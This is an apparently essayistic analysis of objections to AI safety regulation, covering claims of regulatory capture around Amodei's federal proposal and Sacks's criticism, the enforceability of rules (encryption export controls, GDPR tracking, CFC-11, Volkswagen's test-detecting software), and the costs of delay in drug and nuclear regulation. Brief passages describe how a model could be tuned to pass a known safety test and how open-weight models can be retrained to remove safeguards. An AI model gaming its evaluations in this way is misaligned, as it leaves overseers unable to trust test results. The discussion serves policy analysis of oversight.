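The dispute over capture sharpened in November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive published an outline for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The outline is based on five principles. Developers would have to assess the risks of each frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models and could block a release or a training run. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. An agency would hold back any model whose capabilities had outgrown its safeguards.

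David Sacks called this "regulatory capture" the same day. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as arguing that the requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs with a single family of models, and that they would not work for the many small custom models businesses are now building.

That objection depends on where the threshold is set. Sacks was also criticising a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of the computing behind the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He had attacked the same number in October, when a draft bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the bill's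 ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". If so, a higher threshold with a revenue condition, like California's, would address much of his complaint.

Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. VandeHei and Allen give this as the main answer to Sacks. It is a good reason to cover small developers, but it doesn't make audits cheaper for them. Legislators could set lighter duties for smaller companies, as California's law does.

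Sacks had made a more direct accusation of capture in September, after Amodei proposed in an earlier essay that the leading companies slow down together. As Erickson reports in The Alpena News, Sacks accused the companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law so that they could "form a cartel". He also said that METR, which Amodei had suggested as an evaluator, had close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. These claims are about who would control the rules. A revenue threshold would not address them, but a ban on financial ties between evaluators and developers, like the one in Illinois, would partly do so.

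The charge about a cartel is harder to assess. An agreement to slow down does restrict competition, and companies that no longer race each other could use the pause to protect their profits. But Amodei argues that commercial competition is dangerous because it pushes developers to take less care. If he is right, the plan would reduce risk partly by reducing competition. Critics who argue that safety rules backfire by entrenching large companies need to show that a market with fewer developers would be more dangerous.

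The waiting period might not help the leading companies. Erickson puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. If only the leading companies had to wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model in research, their rivals could close much of that gap. If every developer had to wait, the gap would probably stay about the same. A developer would gain an advantage mainly if the rule exempted it and covered its rivals.

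Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval system. Erickson adds that the cost of liability grows with what a product does, while an audit costs a start-up as much as a giant. In November Amodei answered that regulation should add to existing liability and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued. A company that wanted regulation to protect it from lawsuits would have asked for the opposite. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei's passages in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees with them.

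Liability also deters small developers less than large ones, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. A company worth $10 million that causes $1 billion in damage can lose only $10 million, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it far too little reason to prevent the accident. Liability is therefore cheap for start-ups partly because they don't have to pay for all the damage from the worst accidents.

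The strongest evidence of an incumbent shaping rules in its own favour is Anthropic's October draft, but this differs from the capture Sacks described. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) criticised the draft for requiring too little. Evaluators could certify themselves. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to stop a dangerous model, and the court would not defer to the department's judgement. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic. The draft would also have overridden the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

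Rules like these would do little to keep out rivals, but they would help the company that wrote them. They support the objection that regulation is futile because incumbents shape the rules until they require almost nothing. Sacks thought the draft bill covered too many companies and Hashim thought it demanded too little of them, and both could be right.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic soon promised changes. In his essay six weeks later, Amodei took a different position on the states, saying that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards and leave states free to go further. The criticism may have changed the company's mind, but the essay is only an outline, and the wording of a new bill would be better evidence.

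The power to stop a training run is the proposal most open to comparison with the Civil Aeronautics Board. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that this power, combined with limits on capability, comes close to "a license to train". In principle it resembles the FAA's certificate more than the board's, since the agency would judge whether a model's safeguards were adequate, not whether the country needed another developer. But the FAA could use published standards for aircraft and crews, whereas there is no agreement yet on what safeguards are adequate for a very capable model. Officials would have to use their own judgement, and they would know the incumbents best. A start-up would also find it harder than Anthropic to pay its staff through a long review. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. Published standards, a deadline for each decision and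 a rule against hearing rivals' objections would help keep the agency from becoming another Civil Aeronautics Board.

### What an incumbent's support is worth

Much of the case against Amodei's plan concerns who proposed it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is currently winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The leading company has an obvious motive to slow its competitors, but it also has the most to lose if a slowdown lets them catch up.

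Companies support rules for many other reasons. They may already do what the rule requires, want one national law instead of several state laws, hope for a better reputation, or believe the danger is real. Several of these motives can apply at once. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this in 1983 with American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers for profit. The bootleggers' support didn't show whether the laws reduced drinking.

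A leading company's support for a safety rule is only weak evidence that the rule would entrench incumbents. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 30% of proposed safety rules would entrench incumbents, and that the company supports 60% of those rules and 40% of the others. Out of 100 proposals, it would support 18 that entrench incumbents and 28 that do not. Learning that the company supports a rule would therefore raise the chance that the rule entrenches incumbents from 30% to 39%, while learning that it opposes the rule would lower the chance to 22%.

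A company's opposition to a rule has been a misleading sign of whether the rule would hurt it. American technology companies fought the GDPR, but Google and Facebook gained market share after it took effect, and in 2019 Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg called for other countries to adopt similar rules. AI companies of comparable size also disagree about regulation. Anthropic supported California's law, while Meta attacked the EU's code of practice. Anyone who treats Anthropic's support as proof that safety rules entrench large companies would also have to treat Meta's opposition as proof that they don't.

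Incumbents' positions on a rule are better evidence of whether it protects them when they have long experience of it and stand to lose it. Most of the big American airlines opposed deregulation in the 1970s, although United, the largest, supported it. The airlines had operated under the Civil Aeronautics Board for decades and knew how much its regulation protected them. No AI company has comparable experience of a safety law yet.

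People can distrust AI companies and still support regulating them. Karpf wants regulation to shape the AI market but asks whether the industry should police itself. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also favours regulation and objects to leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI. Both see the risk of regulatory capture as a reason for someone other than the incumbents to write the law.

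## Can the rules be enforced?

Critics who call AI safety rules unenforceable are making a futility objection, but they can mean three different things by it.

Some critics who say a rule can't be enforced mean that nobody can detect a breach. They need to show that a developer could break the rule without leaving traces that a regulator, rival, employee or outside researcher would find. Others mean that nobody will punish a breach, because the fine is trivial, the offender is out of reach or the regulator has too few staff. Their best evidence is a record of known violations that went unpunished, though each of those violations is also evidence that breaches can be detected. Still others expect companies to obey the rule but the danger to remain, because the rule targets the wrong thing. Compliance figures can't test this claim, so these critics need to show that harm continues among companies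 that comply.

These problems also need different remedies. Inspectors help with hidden breaches, and larger fines help with breaches that carry too small a penalty, but enforcing a badly aimed rule more firmly only makes it more expensive. In the offset formula, the direct benefit D is roughly the share of companies that comply multiplied by the benefit of full compliance. Weak detection and weak punishment lower the first term, and bad aim lowers the second.

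### What a breach has to cost

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker analysed lawbreaking as a gamble. Let p be the chance that a regulator catches and fines a company, F the fine, and G what the company gains by breaking the rule. The fine deters a company that cares only about money if

p × F > G.

California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million. Suppose a large developer could save $200,000 by skipping a risk assessment that it promised in its published framework. The fine deters it only if the chance of punishment is above 20%. If skipping the assessment saves $2 million, the developer would come out ahead even if regulators caught it every time. The table repeats the calculation for New York's fine for later violations and for the EU's ceiling at a company with a turnover of €20 billion, treating a euro as a dollar.

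| Gain from the breach | Chance needed with a $1 million fine | With a $3 million fine | With a €600 million fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 20% | 7% | 0.03% |
| $2 million | No chance is enough | 67% | 0.3% |
| $50 million | No chance is enough | No chance is enough | 8% |

A company could plausibly gain $50 million by rushing out a model ahead of a rival. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in two days, and more than $1 million in an hour.

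The fine alone, then, deters only minor breaches of California's law. But if exposure would also cost a developer $20 million in lost customers, a 10% chance of getting caught has an expected cost of $2.1 million, including the fine, which is enough to deter the $2 million breach. Many people also obey laws without doing this calculation, and the major AI developers were publishing safety frameworks before any state required them. A fine that is too small is a reason to expect breaches from a developer under pressure, but it doesn't show that every developer will ignore the law.

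Legislators can also raise p instead of F. California does this at little cost to the state by protecting staff who report breaches, and Illinois's yearly audits should raise p from 2028.

### Encryption spread, but slowly

In the 1990s the United States controlled exports of encryption software under its weapons export rules. A company needed a State Department licence to sell strong encryption abroad, but it could export mass-market software fairly easily if the keys were only 40 bits long. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the time needed to try every possible key. Forty-bit keys gave little protection. In 1995 a French researcher found one in eight days with about 120 workstations, and by January 1997 somebody had done it in three and a half hours.

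The fullest assessment from the time is the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which a committee of outside experts wrote for the US government. The controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption so that American intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign messages. Senior officials accepted that the agencies would eventually lose this ability, so a fair test of whether the controls were futile is how much delay they achieved.

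The committee concluded that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of encryption worldwide. American companies made over half of the world's sales of information technology, and the controls had clearly limited what they could sell abroad. Foreign companies had not filled the gap. Many sold separate encryption programs, but very few built encryption into the general-purpose software people already used. People encrypt less when it takes an extra step.

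However, it is uncertain how much encryption foreigners would have used without the controls. Few Americans used encryption either, though they could legally use any kind they liked, so indifference probably explains much of the low use abroad. The United States is also an imperfect comparison, because the controls affected products there too. Netscape sold a strong version of its web browser in shops but offered a weak one for download, because foreigners could download it too, and far more Americans had the weak one. Microsoft shipped a version of Windows worldwide with 40-bit encryption as standard. The controls were meant to protect national security but left many Americans easier to spy on, so there is good evidence for a jeopardy objection here.

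The controls did nothing against some of the most important targets. Major powers wrote their own encryption, and some foreign targets already used systems that were unbreakable in practice. Companies also had legal ways around the rules. For example, an American company could sell a foreign partner a program and its source code without encryption, and the partner could add the encryption and resell it.

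Customs officers had little chance of stopping the software itself. The committee pointed out that a disk holding an encryption program looks like any other disk, that anyone can copy the program perfectly at almost no cost, and that a person can memorize the underlying mathematics and carry it across a border.

Three years later, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used strong encryption. The survey, based at George Washington University, also found 512 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products.

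These numbers show what people could buy, which is not the same as what they used. Part of the money for the survey came from Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls. The National Research Council's committee had looked at brochures collected for an earlier round of the same survey and found several products with serious weaknesses, including one that accepted a key a single character long. (It added that American products were not necessarily safer.)

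A government advisory report that Hoffman and colleagues quote gives better evidence that foreign companies were gaining customers. Brokat, a German company that barely existed in 1994, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers, and by 1998 it had half of the European market for internet banking software.

The government gave way in stages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001). In December 1996 it raised the key-length limit for easy export to 56 bits, and allowed longer keys if a third party held a spare copy that the authorities could obtain. In September 1999 it announced that companies could export encryption with keys of almost any length without a spare copy, and the new rules followed in January 2000.

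So the futility objection was right about foreign governments with their own cryptographers and about the long run, but wrong, or at least premature, about ordinary users in the first half of the 1990s. Whether a few years' delay was worth the damage to American companies and their customers is a separate question. The committee recommended relaxing the controls gradually without abolishing them.

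### Tracking in apps barely changed

The GDPR has a different problem, because breaches of its tracking rules are often easy to find. Trackers are companies that collect data about people across many apps or websites and combine it into profiles. *Before and after GDPR* (Kollnig, Binns and colleagues, 2021) searched the code of nearly two million Android apps from Google's British store for web addresses that belong to tracking companies. It covered 958,270 apps downloaded in August and September 2017, before the law took effect, and 1,000,750 downloaded in early 2020.

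| | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Apps with at least one tracker's address | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Tracking companies in the median app | 5 | 5 |
| Apps with more than ten tracking companies | 15.3% | 15.8% |

Two gaps in the method limit how far this finding supports the futility argument. An address in the code doesn't show that the app sends data there, so an app that began asking users for permission would look the same as before. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't rule out that tracking would have grown much faster without the law. Kollnig and colleagues accept that their figures can't show what the GDPR caused.

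Adding the missing comparison can change the answer. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2024) followed 294 web publishers from May 2017 to December 2019, some subject to the law and some not. Tracking increased in both groups, so a before-and-after count would have suggested that the law did nothing or even backfired. But tracking increased less where the law applied, by about four trackers per publisher, or 15%. The law did most to reduce trackers that collect and share personal data, and had little effect on advertising trackers. The sample is small and covers websites, so the study doesn't prove that the law also restrained tracking in apps, but it makes the flat figures for apps much weaker evidence that the law was futile.

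Where the law did fail, the problem seems to have been punishing violators. Researchers could scan a million apps automatically, and some of them had earlier found that few apps obtained the consent the law required. Regulators could have run the same scan, but many had tight budgets, and the law lets a technology company deal mainly with the regulator in the country where it has its European headquarters. For many of the largest companies that is Ireland, where most major cases were still unresolved in 2021. France, however, fined Google more than once.

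Nobody has shown whether the GDPR as a whole worked or was futile. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) reviewed research on European data protection law from 1995 to March 2022 and found "little or no" work that tested the GDPR against its stated objectives. Researchers had mostly studied material that was easy to collect, such as privacy policies. One study in the review scored the policies of 300 popular websites for readability, and about 97% fell below the recommended level.

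AI safety laws could produce the same result. A developer can publish a framework that covers all ten of California's topics but is too vague to hold the developer to anything, and a researcher who counted published frameworks would still record full compliance.

### Air samples exposed a banned gas

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers used to make insulating foam until scientists found that it destroys the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the layer, countries agreed to stop making CFC-11 by 2010. They report their own production, and according to those reports they had all stopped on time.

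Measurements of the atmosphere provided an independent check. Two scientific networks, one run by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), measure the gas at 13 remote sites around the world. Old foam and refrigeration equipment still leaks it, but with no new production its concentration should have fallen faster every year. By 2013 it was falling more slowly. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* reports that in 2018 scientists led by the agency's Stephen Montzka announced that emissions in 2014 to 2016 had been over 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, above the average for 2002 to 2012. CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, describes this as the first known substantive violation of the treaty.

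Finding the source took about another year. Remote stations show how much gas there is in total but not where it came from. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* explains how scientists used two closer stations, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where concentrations jumped whenever polluted air passed over. By tracing the winds backwards, they attributed about 7,000 tonnes a year, or 40 to 60% of the global rise, to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* reports that campaigners at the Environmental Investigation Agency and reporters at the *New York Times* had already found evidence that Chinese foam makers were using the gas.

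The Chinese government closed illegal plants, and emissions fell quickly. These are the estimates published by NOAA (2021), in thousands of tonnes a year:

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 | 7 |
| 2014–2017 | 70 | 15 |
| 2019 | 52 | 5 |

The world totals could be wrong by 10,000 tonnes either way, but the changes between periods are more certain. Both networks recorded the fall, which began before the pandemic closed factories in 2020. China's inspectors had found much less illegal production than was implied by air samples taken hundreds of miles away, so the samples were a better measure of the cheating than the inspections.

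Detection took about five years from the first slowdown to the announcement, and in that time factories did irreversible damage. The new foam may hold between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11, which will leak out over many years. NOAA still expects the harm to the ozone layer to be small if the fall in production lasts. Because of gaps in monitoring, scientists never identified the source of much of the remaining increase.

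The same treaty doesn't restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because its drafters assumed that very little would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that this assumption was wrong. They project that 3.6% of the amount produced will leak, against an earlier estimate of 0.5%, and that the leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years, according to a summary by the International Institute of Refrigeration. Factories can contribute to this harm while fully complying with the treaty, so amending it would help where more inspectors would not.

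Detection also depends on continued funding. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (September 2026) reported a World Meteorological Organization warning that scientists are losing the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery.

### Volkswagen passed the tests and failed on the road

From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that passed the official emissions test, which takes place on rollers in a laboratory. Software in the cars detected the test from signs such as a steering wheel that never turned, and switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, so officials could have kept repeating the laboratory test without noticing.

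In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars around California with measuring equipment in the back. The council hoped to show that diesel cars could meet strict American limits, not to find fraud. One of the two Volkswagens emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other up to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

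The engineers published their results in May 2014, about six years after the first of these cars went on sale. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled some cars, but California's regulators tested them again and found that they still polluted too much. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models. The software was in nearly half a million cars in the United States and about 11 million worldwide.

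The weak point was the chance of getting caught, not the size of the fine. American law allowed a penalty of up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion in total. Even if cheating was worth $1 billion to Volkswagen, a 6% chance of getting caught should have been enough to deter it. The company's managers presumably thought the chance was lower, and they would have been right if the official test had been the only check. Volkswagen later agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion in the United States on buying back or repairing cars and on other remedies, and to pay a further $4.3 billion in penalties.

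An AI developer could also tune a model to do well on a safety test it knows in advance. The equivalent of a road test is for outsiders to examine the version customers use, with questions the developer has not seen. Anyone can do some of this with a public model, but outsiders can't examine a model used only inside the company unless the developer or the law gives them access.

### What makes a breach hard to hide or repeat

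Regulators took years to stop CFC-11 and the Volkswagen software, and they mostly failed to contain encryption. The table compares these cases with the two parts of AI development that safety rules might cover.

| | Who has to comply | Can anyone copy it at no cost? | Can outsiders measure it? | Physical bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption software | Hundreds of companies, then anyone with a copy | Yes | Hardly | None |
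| Tracking in apps | A great many app developers | Yes | Yes, by scanning code | None |
| CFC-11 | An unknown number of factories | No | Yes, in the air | Chemical plants |
| Diesel cars | A few dozen carmakers | No | Yes, on the road | Car factories |
| Large training runs | A few developers | No | The computers, but not the safety work | Chips and electricity |
| Released open-weight models | Anyone with a copy | Yes | Hardly | None |

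Outside measurement was decisive in both cases that regulators reversed, but it was not enough for apps. Scientists needed only to persuade one government to close some factories, whereas a regulator trying to stop illegal tracking app by app would have had to pursue thousands of developers. A better approach is to look for the few companies that all the others depend on. A handful of firms write most of the tracking code that app developers use, and Google both writes such code and runs the store. Kollnig and colleagues thought that new policies at these gatekeepers might soon change more than the law had.

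### Large training runs are hard to hide

Finishing a training run at the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations in three months takes about 32,000 chips as fast as those in the earlier cost estimate. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they draw 45 megawatts, about as much as 37,000 American homes. The leading models take around ten times as much computing. A site with this many chips needs a grid connection, planning permission and deliveries from a very small number of suppliers, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the leading AI chips. A government could compile a list of these sites from sales and electricity records.

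A determined developer could get round this by using 8,000 chips for a year instead, which would draw only 11 megawatts, or by dividing the work between several ordinary data centres. Both would slow training, and a model that takes a year to train may be out of date when it is finished.

Progress in training methods is a bigger threat to a rule based on computing. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years. A developer could then train an equally dangerous model without coming under the American laws. The rule would still be enforceable, but it would miss such models until legislators lowered the threshold.

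Under the laws now in force, however, finding the computers is easier than checking whether a developer complied. An electricity meter can show that a company is training something large, but not whether it ran the tests described in its framework or left an alarming result out of its summary. Only employees, auditors or officials with access to the company's records can find that out. The objection that nobody can see a breach is therefore weak against a rule on who may train a large model, such as a licence, and much stronger against California's law, which requires no outside audit. California's reporting rule also doesn't cover some problems, so a developer can legally keep quiet about them.

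AI companies should be easier to punish than app developers were. The companies that train the largest models are few and well known, and most have customers, offices and bank accounts in places that have these laws. The fines may not be large enough, but legislators can change them. A foreign developer with no business in California or Europe remains out of reach, as a foreign encryption company was.

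### Released models are hard to recall

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, copies can spread as freely as encryption software did in the 1990s. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so access to chips is no longer a bottleneck. Users can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training. If a law ordered everyone to delete a dangerous model, hardly anyone except law-abiding companies would comply.

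The encryption controls still had some effect on ordinary users, and rules on released models might too. Most people prefer a supported product from a company they know to a file they have to set up themselves. If the main download sites and cloud services removed a model, casual use would probably fall.

But people who would use a model to do serious harm are a bigger worry than casual users, and partial enforcement does very little to reduce that danger. It works much better against pollution, because when the world's factories emit half as much CFC-11, they do about half as much new damage. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon, deleting half of the copies barely reduces the danger, because one person needs only one copy.

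Rules on open-weight models therefore have to work before release, while one company still controls the model and has a reason to comply. The EU requires developers to test a model and reduce its risks at that stage, whether or not they intend to publish the parameters. A regulator can check the tests and fine a developer that skipped them, as long as the developer does business in Europe.

The comparison with encryption is also too pessimistic about the future. A good encryption method stays strong for decades, so once it was public, governments had little left to control. An open-weight model stays as capable as it was at release, but anyone who wants a more capable one has to wait for a developer to train it, which will again take tens of thousands of chips. Governments can therefore still set conditions on future models, even though they can't recall those already released.

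## Do safety rules cost more than they save?

Even if everyone obeys a law, the public may lose more than it gains when the law keeps one dangerous product off the market and holds back ten useful ones as well. The strongest version of this jeopardy objection concerns the incentives of the officials who enforce the law. Newspapers print the victims' names and legislators hold hearings when an official approves a product that kills people. But if an official delays a product that would have saved people, they die of the illness they already had, and hardly anyone connects their deaths with the delay. Officials who want to keep their jobs will therefore delay too much.

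Alexander Schmidt, who ran the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), complained in 1974 that he could not find one case of Congress investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug. He said hearings that criticised its approvals were too frequent to count. Officials also win praise for holding products back. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's most famous reviewer, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in thousands of babies abroad, and President Kennedy gave her an award for distinguished service (Cato Institute, 2024).

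### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can approve something harmful or hold back something useful. More testing makes a harmful approval less likely, but it also makes people wait longer for products that turn out to be safe.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new medicine would save 1,000 lives a year but has a 5% chance of a hidden fault that would kill H people before anyone withdrew it. A year of testing would catch the fault 80% of the time. During that year, 1,000 people would die whom the medicine would have saved. Testing would prevent 0.05 × 0.8 × H deaths on average, so the delay is worthwhile only if H is above 25,000.

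In general, if q is the chance of a fault, c the chance that testing catches it, B the yearly benefit of the product and T the length of the delay in years, testing is worth the wait when

q × c × H > B × T.

The left-hand side is the rule's direct benefit, D in the offset formula, and the right-hand side is the other loss, L.

The last column of the table shows what an official would do if they counted one death from an approved product as equal to ten deaths from delay.

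| Deaths if the fault gets through (H) | Deaths that testing prevents, on average | Lives lost by waiting | Better choice | Choice of an official who fears blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 1,000 | Release | Release |
| 10,000 | 400 | 1,000 | Release | Wait |
| 100,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | Wait | Wait |
| 1,000,000 | 40,000 | 1,000 | Wait | Wait |

The official's fear of blame leads to the wrong decision only when the fault could kill between 2,500 and 25,000 people. If it could kill a million, an official who counted every death equally would wait too. The argument about blame is therefore strongest for products that could do moderate harm, and much weaker for the catastrophes that AI safety laws are meant to prevent.

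But a large possible harm is not enough to justify waiting if it is very unlikely. If the chance of a fault that kills a million people were one in 100,000, a year of testing would prevent only 8 deaths on average, while the delay would still lead to 1,000. The length of the delay also matters. With the original 5% chance, if the tests took a month instead of a year, waiting would be worthwhile for any H above about 2,100.

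### The 1962 drug law

From 1938, American companies had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but they could sell it if the agency did not object within 60 days. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which effectively ended the 60-day deadline. Companies now also had to prove that a drug worked, and to submit their plans before testing it on people.

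Companies then introduced far fewer new medicines. According to Sam Peltzman's figures, reproduced in a Stanford University course handout, introductions of new chemical entities (drugs whose active ingredient nobody had sold before) fell from an average of 42 a year from 1951 to 1962 to 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

In 1973, two years before his study of car safety, Peltzman blamed the law for all of this fall in new drugs. He fitted an equation to the years before 1962 that predicted the number of new drugs from measures of demand, such as the number of prescriptions. He then used the equation to forecast the following years and treated the entire shortfall as the law's effect. The Becker Friedman Institute explains that he judged whether the law was worthwhile by comparing the value of the missing drugs with the benefit of keeping ineffective ones off the market. Expert ratings suggested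 that fewer than 10% of new drugs had been ineffective even before the law, so there were few ineffective drugs for it to keep out.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, objected that a shortfall calculated in this way includes the effect of everything else that changed after 1962. They listed four rival explanations:

- Only trivial drugs had disappeared, and the number of important ones had held steady, as the FDA argued at first.
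- Researchers had used up the easy opportunities in the 1950s, as the FDA argued later.
- Thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies. The economist Stanley Lebergott thought it would have cut the number of new drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".
- Better toxicology had made testing more thorough and more expensive, whatever the law required.

The claim that companies stopped making only trivial drugs doesn't fit the sales figures well. New chemical entities introduced from 1957 to 1961 captured 20% of the American prescription market, while those introduced from 1967 to 1971 captured 5.5%. The share would have fallen much less if the only drugs lost were ones that nobody needed.

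The other three explanations should apply to Britain as much as to the United States. British companies had access to the same science, and British families had suffered from thalidomide. But until 1971, Britain did not require formal proof that a drug worked. Grabowski and colleagues therefore used Britain as a comparison group, and measured how many new drugs each country's industry discovered per $1 million spent on research, at 1963 prices.

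| New drugs per $1 million of research | 1960–61 | 1966–70 | 1970–74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.232 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| Britain | 0.408 | 0.144 | 0.061 |

By the late 1960s, research productivity had fallen about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If it had fallen only threefold in the United States, each new American drug would have needed about half as much research spending. Using more careful versions of this comparison, Grabowski and colleagues estimated that the law had raised the cost of a new drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, more than a third of the total increase.

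The British figures cover only two years before 1962, so the starting point is shaky. But the other known biases make the estimate too low. Britain tightened its own safety reviews in 1963, and the American law raised costs for British companies that hoped to sell in the United States. Events after 1971 also support the comparison. Once Britain required proof that drugs worked, its productivity fell by more than half, while American productivity fell by about a quarter.

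Peltzman was therefore right that the law greatly reduced the supply of new medicines, but wrong to blame it for the whole fall. It is harder to say whether the law did more harm than good. Charles Hooper and David Henderson, quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, believe it did. They call the law a second and worse tragedy, and say people have died because of it for six decades because companies developed fewer good drugs. In the Cato Institute's magazine, they also cite two drug researchers who thought thalidomide would have passed the tests the new law required.

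The second point is weaker than it looks, because the law also removed the 60-day deadline. Under the old rules, Kelsey could stop thalidomide only by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, and a less stubborn reviewer might have let the deadline pass. The death toll is also uncertain, because nobody can list the drugs companies did not develop or count the people those drugs would have saved. Peltzman's estimate of the law's benefits probably leaves out disasters like thalidomide. He counted drugs that did not work, but such disasters are so rare that a few hundred ordinary drugs would probably not include one.

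Regulators can also move quickly when everyone can see the victims of delay. In 2020, while the news reported COVID-19 deaths every day, the FDA authorised the first vaccine three weeks after the manufacturers applied. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later study of drug regulation, concludes that accelerated vaccine approval had "unprecedented net benefits".

### Closing nuclear plants

Nuclear power is another test case, because Germany and Japan gave up a large supply of electricity after the March 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. Germany closed roughly half of its nuclear capacity that year and planned to close the rest. Japan shut down its reactors and restarted few of them in the following years.

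Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated that closing Germany's reactors cost between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly because air pollution from burning fossil fuels killed people early. They trained a machine-learning model on records from 2010 to 2019 to predict each power plant's hourly output from demand, fuel prices, renewable supply and the limits of the grid. They then compared Germany as it was with a Germany in which the reactors had kept running (Deschenes 2022, *Out of phase*). Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, even after allowing for faster investment in renewables.

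The best-known number from this research is the 1,100 extra deaths a year reported in the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. It comes from an earlier draft (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019), which put the total cost at about $12 billion a year. The published cost range is lower, so the number of deaths may be too high as well.

Even the lower end of the range is hard to justify by the risk of an accident. If a major nuclear accident would cost €200 billion, the closures would have to remove a 1.5% yearly chance of one to be worth €3 billion a year. That is one accident every 67 years in the German reactors alone. At €8 billion a year, it would be one every 25 years. The world has more than 400 reactors, and they have had two accidents on that scale in about 70 years.

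Yet a 2015 survey found that 81% of Germans supported the policy. Deschenes suggests that people remember Chernobyl and Fukushima but can seldom trace a death from air pollution to a particular power station. If so, the voters had the same bias that Schmidt saw in Congress.

In Japan, the nuclear shutdown did harm by raising electricity prices, especially in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power, and people heated their homes less in winter. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated that this caused about 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of the country's population. In a summary published by the Cato Institute (2020), they compared this with the deaths from the accident, a projected 130 from radiation and an estimated 1,232 from the evacuation. Higher prices caused more deaths than the accident only if the cities' results hold for the whole country, which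 is likely but not certain.

This comparison doesn't show whether Japan should have kept its reactors open, because closing them could not undo a past accident. The relevant comparison is between the deaths from higher prices and the deaths that future accidents would have caused. Japan has more earthquakes than Germany, so its risk was larger, but the closures would have had to prevent another accident as deadly as Fukushima within about four years to prevent as many deaths as they caused.

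### Forecasts of compliance cost

Opponents also often predict that obeying a rule will be ruinously expensive. This prediction is easier to check than a claim about missing medicines, because researchers can compare the forecast with what companies later spent.

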